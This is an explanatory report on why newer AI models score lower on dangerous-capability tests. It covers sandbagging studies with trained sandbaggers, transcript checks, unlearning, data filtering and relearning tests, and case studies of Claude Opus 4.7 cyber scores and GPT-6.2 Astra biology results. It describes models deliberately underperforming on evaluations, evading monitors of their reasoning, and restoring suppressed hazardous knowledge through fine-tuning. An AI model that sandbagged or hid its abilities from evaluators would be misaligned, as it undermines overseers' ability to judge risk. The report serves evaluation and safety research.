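Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, gave mixed results. They showed features related to errors and hedging in both sandbaggers. But in the ordinary model that the red team had used to make the sandbaggers, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though that model hadn't refused anything. An investigator could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

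### Training on correct answers

In the method that worked best, the blue team took, for each test, a transcript of a stronger model solving one task that the tested model struggled with. It trained the tested model on that transcript many times, then reran the whole test. A large jump in score after training on a single example suggests that the model already had the ability.

This training restored Cedar's full performance on every test where it had held back. The team ran out of time before trying it on hacking challenges, but in a later experiment it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Oak's secret trigger had raised that score by only 13 points, so the gain after training can greatly overstate how much ability a model was hiding.

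Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer can use the higher score to judge how dangerous the model could be without knowing why the score rose, but it needs to know whether the model was sandbagging before it trusts the model's other results.

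The training examples have to come from the test in question. Training on other tests helped with Cedar but did almost nothing for Oak, which sandbagged in only one area. Training the models not to refuse didn't raise either sandbagger's score, so a low score from a helpful-only version doesn't rule out sandbagging.

One example may not be enough for a frontier model. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to fail, and such models may be easier to restore than one that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so people would have to write the examples, and they may not know the right answers on open-ended research tasks. Developers could reward good results instead, but they would have nothing to reward if the model never made a real attempt. A model might also perform well whenever it recognised training and hold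 back later. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models across both rounds, too few to estimate how often any method would work.

### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe a light version of the transcript check. A Claude model reads a sample of transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and scores each one for signs of sandbagging and anything strange. Researchers then review those with elevated scores. The biology transcripts come from helpful-only versions of the models being tested.

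| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 1,000 | 20 | One possible case |
| Opus 5 (July) | 850 | 18 | Generally no signs that would have affected results |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 800 | 1 | Generally no signs that would have affected results |

The standard for flagging varied a little, so the falling numbers don't show that sandbagging became rarer. The one flagged Mythos 5.1 transcript had turned into gibberish.

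In 16 of the 18 transcripts that Anthropic flagged for Opus 5, the model found a way to get more points but chose not to use it because that would be gaming the test. Mythos Preview made similar choices, and some of them lost it the entire score for the task. These choices are deliberate and lower the score, but they don't hide an ability that the test was meant to measure. If a predecessor took the shortcuts that a new model rejects, the new model could score lower without being any less capable. Counting the shortcuts as failures for both models would correct for this.

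Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to any finding of sandbagging. It also found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in April Anthropic had acknowledged a remaining risk of sandbagging in its tests of how well Mythos Preview could evade oversight, because it hadn't fine-tuned the model on those tasks, the method that finally exposed Cedar.

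### How likely is unprompted sandbagging?

There is a fairly strong case that deliberate underperformance explains only a small part of the lower scores. Anthropic found one possible example in 2,650 transcripts, and its motive was ambiguous. To lower its score on a test by six points, a model would have to deliberately fail at least 6% of the tasks, or about 30 in a sample of 500 transcripts from that test. If a reviewer had even a 10% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 30 would be about 4%.

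The weak point in that calculation is its assumption of independence. A model that can hide its intentions in one transcript can probably hide them in the other 29, and Cedar escaped detection by people who were specifically looking for it. GPT-6 Astra's result under instruction is a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. On this view, clean transcripts no longer rule out sandbagging, and commentators who suspected it in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores raised a reasonable question.

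However, the red team gave Cedar a weaker model to copy and trained it to do so. A model that began sandbagging on its own would have to work out when to fail, on which tasks and how badly, and would probably leave some trace of that in its reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think that the models of late 2025 could not have reliably sandbagged undetected without special training, though they offer no strong assurance of this. Models have improved a good deal since then.

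Unprompted sandbagging therefore still seems an unlikely explanation for any particular drop in score, much less likely than weak elicitation or refusals. How thoroughly to check for it depends on what decisions the score will inform. If the result is far from any capability threshold, reading a sample of transcripts and comparing checkpoints is probably enough. If the lower score would justify weaker safeguards, the developer should also train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and publish the scores from before and after. It should do the same with the predecessor, because this training also raises the scores of models that aren't sandbagging.

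## Finding out whether training removed the capability

When none of the earlier checks explains a lower score, the new model probably is less capable, and the most likely reason is a change in how the developer trained it. The kind of change matters for safety because a user with access to the weights can undo some losses with a few minutes of extra training, while repairing others would take a large collection of specialist text.

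### How training can weaken an ability

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains the model further on conversations, coding tasks and other work. Either stage can leave the model without a particular ability.

In data filtering, the developer removes documents about a dangerous topic before pretraining, so the model trains without most of the material it would need to learn that topic. Scores on the topic should be low from the first checkpoint. Scores on related harmless topics may dip too, because filters also remove some harmless documents.

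Smaller models usually hold fewer facts, and obscure facts tend to be lost first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 on factual questions mainly by getting more obscure facts right, as one would expect of a larger model. Many small models come from distillation, in which the developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's output. A distilled model can also lack knowledge of a whole topic if the developer leaves that topic out of the training examples.

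Later training that concentrates on other skills may leave an ability unchanged while everything else improves. It can also cause forgetting, because the new training changes weights that older abilities depend on. Forgetting should affect several neglected subjects, including harmless ones. It can also be shallow enough to reverse with a different prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, 2023) recovered some lost abilities just by making the prompt look less like the new training tasks, for instance by translating it into another language.

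In unlearning, the developer deliberately trains a finished model to do badly on dangerous material while keeping its other scores steady. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the text concerns a hazardous topic. On a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its general knowledge score fell by only one point, but the model also got much worse at ordinary virology and computer security questions.

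| Cause | Which scores are low | When the gap appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The filtered topic, and its harmless neighbours slightly | From the first checkpoint |
| Smaller or distilled model | Most tests, especially those on obscure facts | From the first checkpoint |
| Training focused on other skills | Neglected skills, which stop improving | Gradually, as other scores rise |
| Forgetting | Several neglected skills, dangerous and harmless | During later training |
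| Unlearning | The targeted topic, sharply | At one identifiable stage |

The patterns overlap, and a developer may use several of these methods in one model, so the table is most useful for ruling out causes. For example, if scores on harmless chemistry and history questions fell along with virology scores, targeted unlearning is a poor explanation.

### Claude Opus 4.7's cyber scores

In early April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave the model only to a small group of partners for defensive work, and planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out the following week. In the announcement, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to lower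 the model's hacking ability without lowering its other abilities. Anthropic didn't describe the method in the announcement or say whether it worked.

The published scores below are all from tests without safeguards. The Opus 4.6 scores come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, where Mowshowitz took them from the Opus 4.7 system card, and the others come from Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
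|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 74% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| Firefox, at least partial exploit | 22.8% | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| ExploitBench, out of 16 | not reported | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. In each, the model gets a description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes from an old version of the browser and has to produce a working attack. It makes 250 attempts, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, without some of the browser's usual defences in place. The ExploitBench scores come from the version of the harness that prompts the model to keep going.

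Opus 4.7 did not clearly get worse at any of this. Its CyberGym score is about a point below Opus 4.6's, but with 1,507 tasks the margin of error on that difference is about three points. It produced three full Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.6 produced two. Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, is too saturated to compare the two models. Mowshowitz reports 96% for both, while *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score.

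But Anthropic was trying to make the model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, so flat scores could be a success if the model improved at everything else. It improved a lot at coding, the closest harmless skill. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. Opus 4.7 therefore closed about 45% of the coding gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it had closed the same share of the gap on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78%. It actually scored five points lower, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

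This is the best evidence that the reduction worked, but it is fairly weak. Coding and hacking don't have to improve at the same rate. Mythos Preview's hacking gains were so large, especially on the Firefox test, that they may depend on something Opus 4.7 lacked for ordinary reasons such as size. A new model can also get worse at some tasks without anyone intending it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, down from 83.7%. That is a bigger drop than on CyberGym, and Anthropic had no safety reason to want a lower BrowseComp score.

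However, Opus 4.7 produced partial Firefox exploits more often than Opus 4.6 did, at 35.2% compared with 22.8% in the table. The 35.2% comes from a later card. Mowshowitz gives 45.2% from Opus 4.7's original card, and Anthropic's note about updated figures mentions only two other models. Both figures for Opus 4.7 are well above 22.8%, so if the training did reduce hacking ability, it doesn't seem to have reduced this part of it.

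Weak elicitation could also explain part of a shortfall. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally than its predecessor and advised users to adjust their prompts and harnesses. The model's new tokenizer can also produce up to 35% more tokens from the same input, so a fixed token limit would leave it less room to work.

Opus 4.8's much better CyberGym and Firefox scores don't settle the question, because they could mean either that Anthropic dropped the reduction and the ability recovered, or that the model improved through ordinary progress. OSS-Fuzz, an internal test in which the model has to find a flaw in fully patched software with no hints and then exploit it, gives some support to the third possibility, that the reduction was real but narrow. Opus 4.8 did no better than Opus 4.7 there, and it never reached the second-highest grade, which Opus 4.7 reached on three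 targets. The cyber section of the Opus 4.8 card doesn't mention the attempted reduction, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic repeated it.

The figures are compatible with a modest reduction, perhaps five points on CyberGym, but they don't show that there was one. To show it, Anthropic would have had to publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, or for checkpoints from just before and just after it.

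Even on the favourable reading, training did far less than the safeguards. Switching on the classifiers cut Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. Any reduction from training was also short-lived in the Opus line. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its card. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a developer that keeps improving its models' programming will find it hard to hold down their hacking ability.

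### Specialised training in biology

OpenAI has trained a model in the opposite direction, towards a sensitive subject, by training GPT-5.5 further on biology to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The specialised model beat GPT-5.5 on useful biological work, often with fewer tokens, and its abilities outside biology stayed about the same. So specialisation doesn't have to cause noticeable forgetting, and a developer that attributes a lower score to training focused on other subjects should have some evidence for it.

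Specialised training also doesn't raise every score in its field equally. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 Pro on virology and biological-threat tests that its training didn't target. This may be because GPT-5.5 Pro could use about ten times as much computation per answer. An evaluator who saw only those scores might have concluded that the specialised training had weakened the model's biology skills.

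OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) covers the newer version. It has one group of evaluations for beneficial work in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, and another group of eight for biological risk, including virology troubleshooting and predicting how coronaviruses enter cells. Readers can compare the two groups to see whether scores rose in both. If scores rose only on the beneficial evaluations, the extra training was probably narrow. If they rose on both, the skills probably overlap, and a developer would struggle to remove one without damaging the other.

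Specialised models also make it harder to choose which predecessor to compare against. A later general-purpose model could score below GPT-Rosalind-6 on a protein task without having lost any capability, because it never had the extra biology training.

### The relearning test

Test scores alone rarely show whether an ability is missing or merely suppressed. Evaluators can investigate this with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune a copy of the model on related material and measure how quickly its score recovers. Recovery takes little training if the model still has the knowledge, and much longer if it never learned it and has to do so from the new material.

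The procedure resembles the training on correct answers that exposed Cedar's sandbagging. That training was meant to get the highest possible score, but here the evaluator measures the score repeatedly during training to find out how much training each gain required.

As with harness tuning, the training material must not contain the answers to the test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts that a method was supposed to have removed into two sets, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first. They trained the model on the first set and tested it on the second. If the model recovered the second set too, the information must still have been in its weights.

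The predecessor needs the same training, since fine-tuning often helps honest, fully capable models a little. One way to express the result is

recovery = (new model after − new model before) / (predecessor after − new model before)

Suppose the predecessor scores 60% and the new model 45%. After training on 200 related questions, they score 62% and 57%. The new model has gained 12 of the 17 points it needed to reach 62%, a recovery of about 71%, so it probably still had most of the missing ability before this training. If it had reached only 47%, recovery would be 12%, and it would be much more likely that the ability was really lost. The evaluator should then continue with more data, because results from 200 questions can't show whether restoring the ability would take a thousand examples or a million.

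A high recovery doesn't show why the ability was suppressed, because unlearning, shallow forgetting and sandbagging can all produce it. Only the developer's records can distinguish unlearning from the other two. A low recovery is also open to doubt unless the same procedure has worked on a model with a known hidden ability.

### What unlearning leaves behind

By this test, most unlearning methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the original accuracy on facts that models had learned in pretraining. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues restored most of the hazardous abilities of RMU-treated models by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples. Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model virology, so the models must have still had that knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable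 More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods.

On an ordinary evaluation, RMU's drop from 63.7% to 31.2% would be hard to distinguish from an almost complete loss of above-chance ability, but someone with the weights could reverse most of the drop in minutes.

Distillation may make unlearning last. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new, randomly initialised model to imitate it. The new model learned the first model's outward behaviour but much less of its suppressed knowledge, so the ability was harder to restore. In the best case, a version of this method matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computing power, which is still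 a lot for a frontier model. The results suggest that a small distilled model with a low score may have lost an ability more thoroughly than a large model that went through unlearning and scores the same.

### What filtering removes

Filtering does better on the relearning test. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. They first used a list of keywords to pick out suspicious documents, then used a trained classifier to examine those more closely, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

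The filtered models scored much lower on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Many of those methods fail within a few dozen steps.

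Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a harmful-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the above-chance score. Results on harmless subjects, such as general science and code, hardly changed.

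An evaluator comparing two models on a 322-question virology test would almost certainly not notice the 2.9-point drop. A developer can therefore filter its training data with some success without a visible fall in the scores in its system card. Based on this experiment, a fall of ten or fifteen points is more than we would expect from filtering alone, although the unfiltered model had so little virology knowledge that there wasn't much to remove.

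Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later tried to filter more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities, and it worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

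Classifiers that filter training data always miss some dangerous documents, so in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) directed what the model learned from such documents into one part of its weights and then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after unlearning with RMU.

The main doubt is whether these results carry over to frontier models. The models tested were all small, and most of the tests asked about facts. A much stronger model may be able to work out some of the missing information from general biology and chemistry, which no developer would want to filter out. The token-filtering result is evidence against this worry because the effect grew with model size, but the largest model in that study had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. A vaccine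 researcher needs some of the same virology as an attacker, and a developer can't restore knowledge the model never learned for trusted customers the way it can turn off refusals for them.

Filtering seems less promising for hacking than for biology. Much of what a biological attacker needs is specialist knowledge, and a developer can at least try to filter out the documents that contain it. A hacker mostly needs to read code carefully, notice errors and try things out, and a developer can't easily filter out skills that come from learning to program well. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it didn't train the model specifically for cyber tasks and attributes its cyber skill to general improvement.

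### Documents and web search

A model may still be able to look up knowledge that is missing from its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could use it when it appeared in the prompt.

So an evaluator should run the test both with and without outside material. In a hypothetical case, the predecessor scores 60% and the new model 45% without outside material. With web search and a folder of scientific papers, they score 66% and 63%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. The new model has lost knowledge, but someone using it with a search tool would hardly notice.

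Searching won't always shrink the gap. Some of the most useful laboratory knowledge is about what tends to go wrong and how to tell, and people often pass it on in person without writing it down. A user may not know what to search for, and a model with incomplete knowledge may not recognise the right paper when it appears. Searching also takes tokens and time. If the new model needs far more of both to reach the same score, an attacker faces a real but limited obstacle.

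Developers who control the search tool can make dangerous information harder to find by blocking certain sites or running a classifier on the documents that come back. A model that relies on search for dangerous facts also leaves a record of its queries, which monitors can check. These measures work only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

### Why recoverability matters more for public weights

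When a developer keeps the weights private, an attacker can restore a suppressed ability only with prompts or through a fine-tuning service the developer sells. The developer can screen the fine-tuning data, test the resulting model and close the attacker's account. An unlearned ability that would return after 16 steps of fine-tuning may therefore stay unavailable to most users. Unlearning can be a sensible extra safeguard in this case, though someone could still steal the weights and restore the ability.

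Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model on any data, attach any search tool and remove its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw the model. The relevant score is therefore the one it reaches after an attacker has made such changes.

Even the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* looks modest when measured by the cost of computing. Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about nine hours, which would cost perhaps $30. The same training would cost about $3,000 for a model a hundred times larger. The cost of computing would not stop a serious attacker from going well beyond the longest attack in the study. It is harder to collect 300 million tokens of good specialist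 text and to know which text is good, and that difficulty probably provides most of the protection.

OpenAI tested for this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, with web browsing for biology and a coding environment for hacking. The resulting model still scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. This is much better evidence about an open-weight model than a low score on the released version, but it depends on OpenAI's staff being at least as good at this kind of training as later attackers.

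### What a developer should disclose

"We changed the training mix" is easy to say after a low score and hard for an outsider to check. To make it credible, the developer should publish:

- what it changed, at which stage, and whether it meant to lower the ability;
- scores for a matched version without the change, or for checkpoints on either side of it;
- scores on harmless tests in the same field;
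- relearning curves for the new model and its predecessor, with the amount and type of training data;
- scores with documents and web search;
- for filtering, the share of data removed and how often the filter missed dangerous documents.

The matched version is the most informative item, and the work it takes to produce depends on the method. For unlearning, the developer already has the checkpoint from just before and only needs to run the tests on it. For filtering, an exact match would require repeating all of pretraining, which nobody will do for a frontier model. A pair of small models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered, is a reasonable substitute if the developer says how small they were. For forgetting, a series of ordinary checkpoints is enough.

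A developer's explanation for a low score deserves more weight if the developer recorded it before testing, because the results could then have contradicted it. For example, a developer might write down that it has filtered virology text and expects virology scores to fall by about ten points while molecular biology scores stay level. If that happens, this is stronger evidence for the explanation than if the developer had first offered it after seeing the scores.

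Developers can reasonably object to publishing all of this, because a detailed list of filtered topics or missed documents would show attackers what to look for, and a relearning recipe would be worse. Developers can instead publish the scores and the amounts of data, and give the rest to an outside reviewer such as AISI. The reviewer could also run the relearning test itself on the developer's servers, without receiving the weights.

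## Judging whether risk has fallen, with GPT-6.2 Astra as the example

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. SecureBio had 18 days to test the model's biology skills, from getting early access on October 26 to delivering its final report on November 13. Some scores were higher than GPT-6 Astra's and others were lower. The public evidence rules out a few explanations for the lower scores but leaves most open. SecureBio also found a fault in the model's refusals that mattered more for risk than any of the scores.

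### The biology results

| SecureBio test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 57.8% | about 61% |
| Updated virology test, with fewer shortcuts | 57.7% | about 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 65.9% | slightly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | lower than GPT-6 Astra |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | 61.6% | lower |
| Reproducing published AI models for biology | 83% on average | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
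| DNA screening | 72.8% | 69.8% |

The scores in the first five rows exclude questions the model refused. The last two rows come from helpful-only versions, which SecureBio calls "railfree".

In the reproduction test, an agent rebuilds biological AI models from the papers that describe them. A score above 100% means the rebuilt model outperformed the published one. GPT-6 Astra averaged 83% over six tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 106.6% on its best task and at least 77.9% on the others, so if it was tested on the same six tasks, weighted equally, its average was at least about 83%. It therefore probably did not score lower than GPT-6 Astra on this test.

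GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the reproduction test is either 1 point or 14, depending on which baseline score is used. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Sol an average of 82%, but the GPT-6 Astra system card gives Sol 69% "across the same six tasks" as Astra. The set of tasks probably changed between the two reports.

WCB consists of open-ended questions about niche facts that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points above GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored six points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. Two falls in a row are harder to attribute to chance than one, although GPT-5.6 Sol's record score may have been partly luck.

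OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that inform its High threshold from those that inform Critical, the more severe level. According to Mowshowitz, scores dropped slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical tests. OpenAI still rated the model High for biology.

Refusals could explain that pattern. OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and that it had adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. If the models then refused more of the High questions, their raw scores would drop even if they knew just as much. OpenAI runs the Critical tests on helpful-only versions, so extra refusals would have little effect there. But the two groups of tests also measure different skills, so the pattern is only a hint that refusals are the cause. Running the High tests on a helpful-only version would show whether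 they are.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some new methods that OpenAI also tried. In one, two experts in pandemic science used a helpful-only version of the model to look for ideas for new biological threats. They judged it weak at this and found that it struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways. The experts kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate users with little specialist knowledge, so the result is reassuring about such users. It is much weaker evidence about what an expert could get from the model with weeks of careful prompting.

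In another new test, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. With so few experiments, it will be hard to tell whether a lower score for the next model is due to chance.

### What the evidence excludes and what it leaves open

The evidence rules out a general decline in capability. OpenAI described the two GPT-6.2 models as its most capable releases for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released externally at its High level for AI self-improvement. Refusals can't explain the three-point fall on the DNA-screening task either, because the helpful-only version didn't refuse any requests.

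**Unequal comparison.** SecureBio tested both models and excluded refusals in the same way, which removes many of the usual mismatches. But excluding refusals can create another. The early GPT-6.2 Astra variant used for the knowledge scores refused almost nothing on the screening task, while the comparable version of GPT-6 Astra refused everything. If GPT-6 Astra also refused more of the knowledge questions, the two models were scored on different sets of questions.

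Suppose a test has 100 questions. The old model refuses the 20 hardest and gets 65% of the other 80 right. If it had answered those 20, it would have got 40% of them right and scored 60% overall. The new model answers everything and scores 61%. The published scores show a four-point fall, even though the new model is slightly better.

The fall from 72.8% to 69.8% is small enough that it could be due to chance. If SecureBio marked each attempt simply as a pass or a fail, it would need about 1,750 independent attempts per model for an unpaired difference of three points to be significant. Partial credit or a paired comparison would reduce that number. The three-point gain in virology could also be due to chance. SecureBio's four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra shared one checkpoint, yet their virology scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread about as large as the model's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

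The lower scores may reflect weak elicitation. OpenAI advertises that the GPT-6.2 models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but a model that tends to finish quickly might stop too early on a long biology problem. SecureBio reduced this risk by getting OpenAI's advice on how to elicit the model's full ability and choosing its own methods, though eighteen days is a short time to learn how a new model fails.

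**Sandbagging.** OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Both findings make sandbagging harder to rule out, but neither is much evidence that it happened. Mowshowitz's suspicion came more from a general worry about sandbagging than from these scores.

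The pattern of scores is some evidence against deliberate underperformance. OpenAI already treated GPT-6 Astra as High for biology, so slightly lower scores on the High tests would do little to help its successor avoid stricter safeguards. Lower scores on the Critical tests would help more, but those scores rose. The model could still have held back part of a larger improvement, or misjudged which tests mattered.

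GPT-6.2 Astra could quite plausibly have a real but narrow loss of specialist knowledge, for instance if it is smaller than its predecessor or if its later training concentrated on other things. OpenAI has been promoting the GPT-6.2 models for professional work at lower cost, which would fit either cause, but a lower price could have many other explanations. If GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse on obscure facts about history or geology, that would suggest a general loss of rare knowledge rather than one specific to dangerous biology.

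| Explanation | Where the public evidence leaves it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal comparison | Open for the knowledge tests, less likely for DNA screening | Score both models on the questions both answered, in the same harness |
| Chance | Open, especially for the three-point changes | A paired comparison, then fresh questions |
| Weak elicitation | Open | Effort curves for both models, run until they flatten |
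| Sandbagging | Open but unlikely | Train copies of both models on a few correct answers and retest |
| Real loss | General loss excluded, narrow loss open | A relearning test for both models, plus obscure questions in harmless subjects |

GPT-6.2 Astra is probably about as capable in dangerous biology as GPT-6 Astra, perhaps with somewhat less specialist knowledge. The evidence is too weak to justify treating it as safer.

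### Lower ability with higher risk

The DNA-screening task also tested refusals. Earlier pre-release OpenAI models refused every request on it, even with the external classifiers switched off. The first GPT-6.2 Astra variant that SecureBio tested this way refused only 2.1%, so the model itself would have done little to stop someone who got past the classifiers.

On ability alone, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 4% lower than GPT-6 Astra in relative terms. But with the classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra gave no help on this task, while the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra attempted nearly everything. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before continuing. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, but warned that the help might still transfer to a harmful one.

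SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. With the classifiers off, the updated variant refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user making a direct request would not have received an answer.

The second layer, the model's own refusals, still matters because jailbreaks may get past a classifier and developers sometimes switch classifiers off for trusted customers. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful requests. If the model refuses 95% of those, 1 harmful request in 1,000 receives help, compared with about 20 in 1,000 if it refuses only 2%. A 4% drop in the quality of the help would barely offset a twentyfold rise in how often people get it. The real rise would probably be smaller, since a prompt that gets past a classifier may well get past the model's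 refusals too.

A perfect refusal rate on one task doesn't show that the safeguards work elsewhere. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused the DNA-screening task outright. But on BioTIER, a broader test of refusals in biology, it refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. Direct requests are also easier to refuse than jailbreaks, and Mowshowitz considered the fall in GPT-6.2's jailbreak resistance only partly fixed.

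Safeguards can also change the estimated risk, even when no model has changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months, which capability scores could not have revealed.

### Access, price, tools and the older model

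Risk also depends on how many people can use a model and who they are. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026, whereas it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, in its coding product Codex and through its API. A slightly weaker model that many more people can use may be more dangerous overall, although customer checks and monitoring can offset some of the added risk.

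A cheaper model allows more attempts for the same money, which can offset a lower success rate. Suppose the old model costs $10 per attempt at some harmful task and succeeds 40% of the time, while the new one costs $4 and succeeds 30% of the time. The average cost of a success falls from $25 to about $13. Price matters more in hacking than in biology, where slow feedback makes accuracy more important.

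**Tools.** SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks (work that can serve both good and harmful ends), but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. A model like this becomes more dangerous when a skilled person uses it, or when someone connects it to good biological software or an automated laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra's strong results at rebuilding biological AI models may therefore matter more than its loss of factual knowledge. OpenAI has started to look at laboratory work directly. An outside company, Sequitur Research, had the model edit the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, but nobody has yet decided what result would cause concern.

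Releasing a weaker model reduces risk only if the developer also withdraws or restricts the stronger one. Suppose an attacker would have a 2% chance of success with the predecessor and a 1.5% chance with the new model. While both are available, the attacker can choose the predecessor, so the new release hasn't reduced the risk. Risk could even rise if the new model's safeguards are so easy to beat that attackers prefer it despite its lower ability.

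An evaluator should therefore report separately on how the new model's ability compares with its predecessor's and how much harm people could do with everything the developer offers after the release. A biology score is only one input to the second assessment.

### Combining the evidence

Few checks give a definite answer, so the evaluator has to combine several uncertain ones. Using Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the starting estimate for each explanation by how likely the new result would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the estimates so that they add up to 100%.

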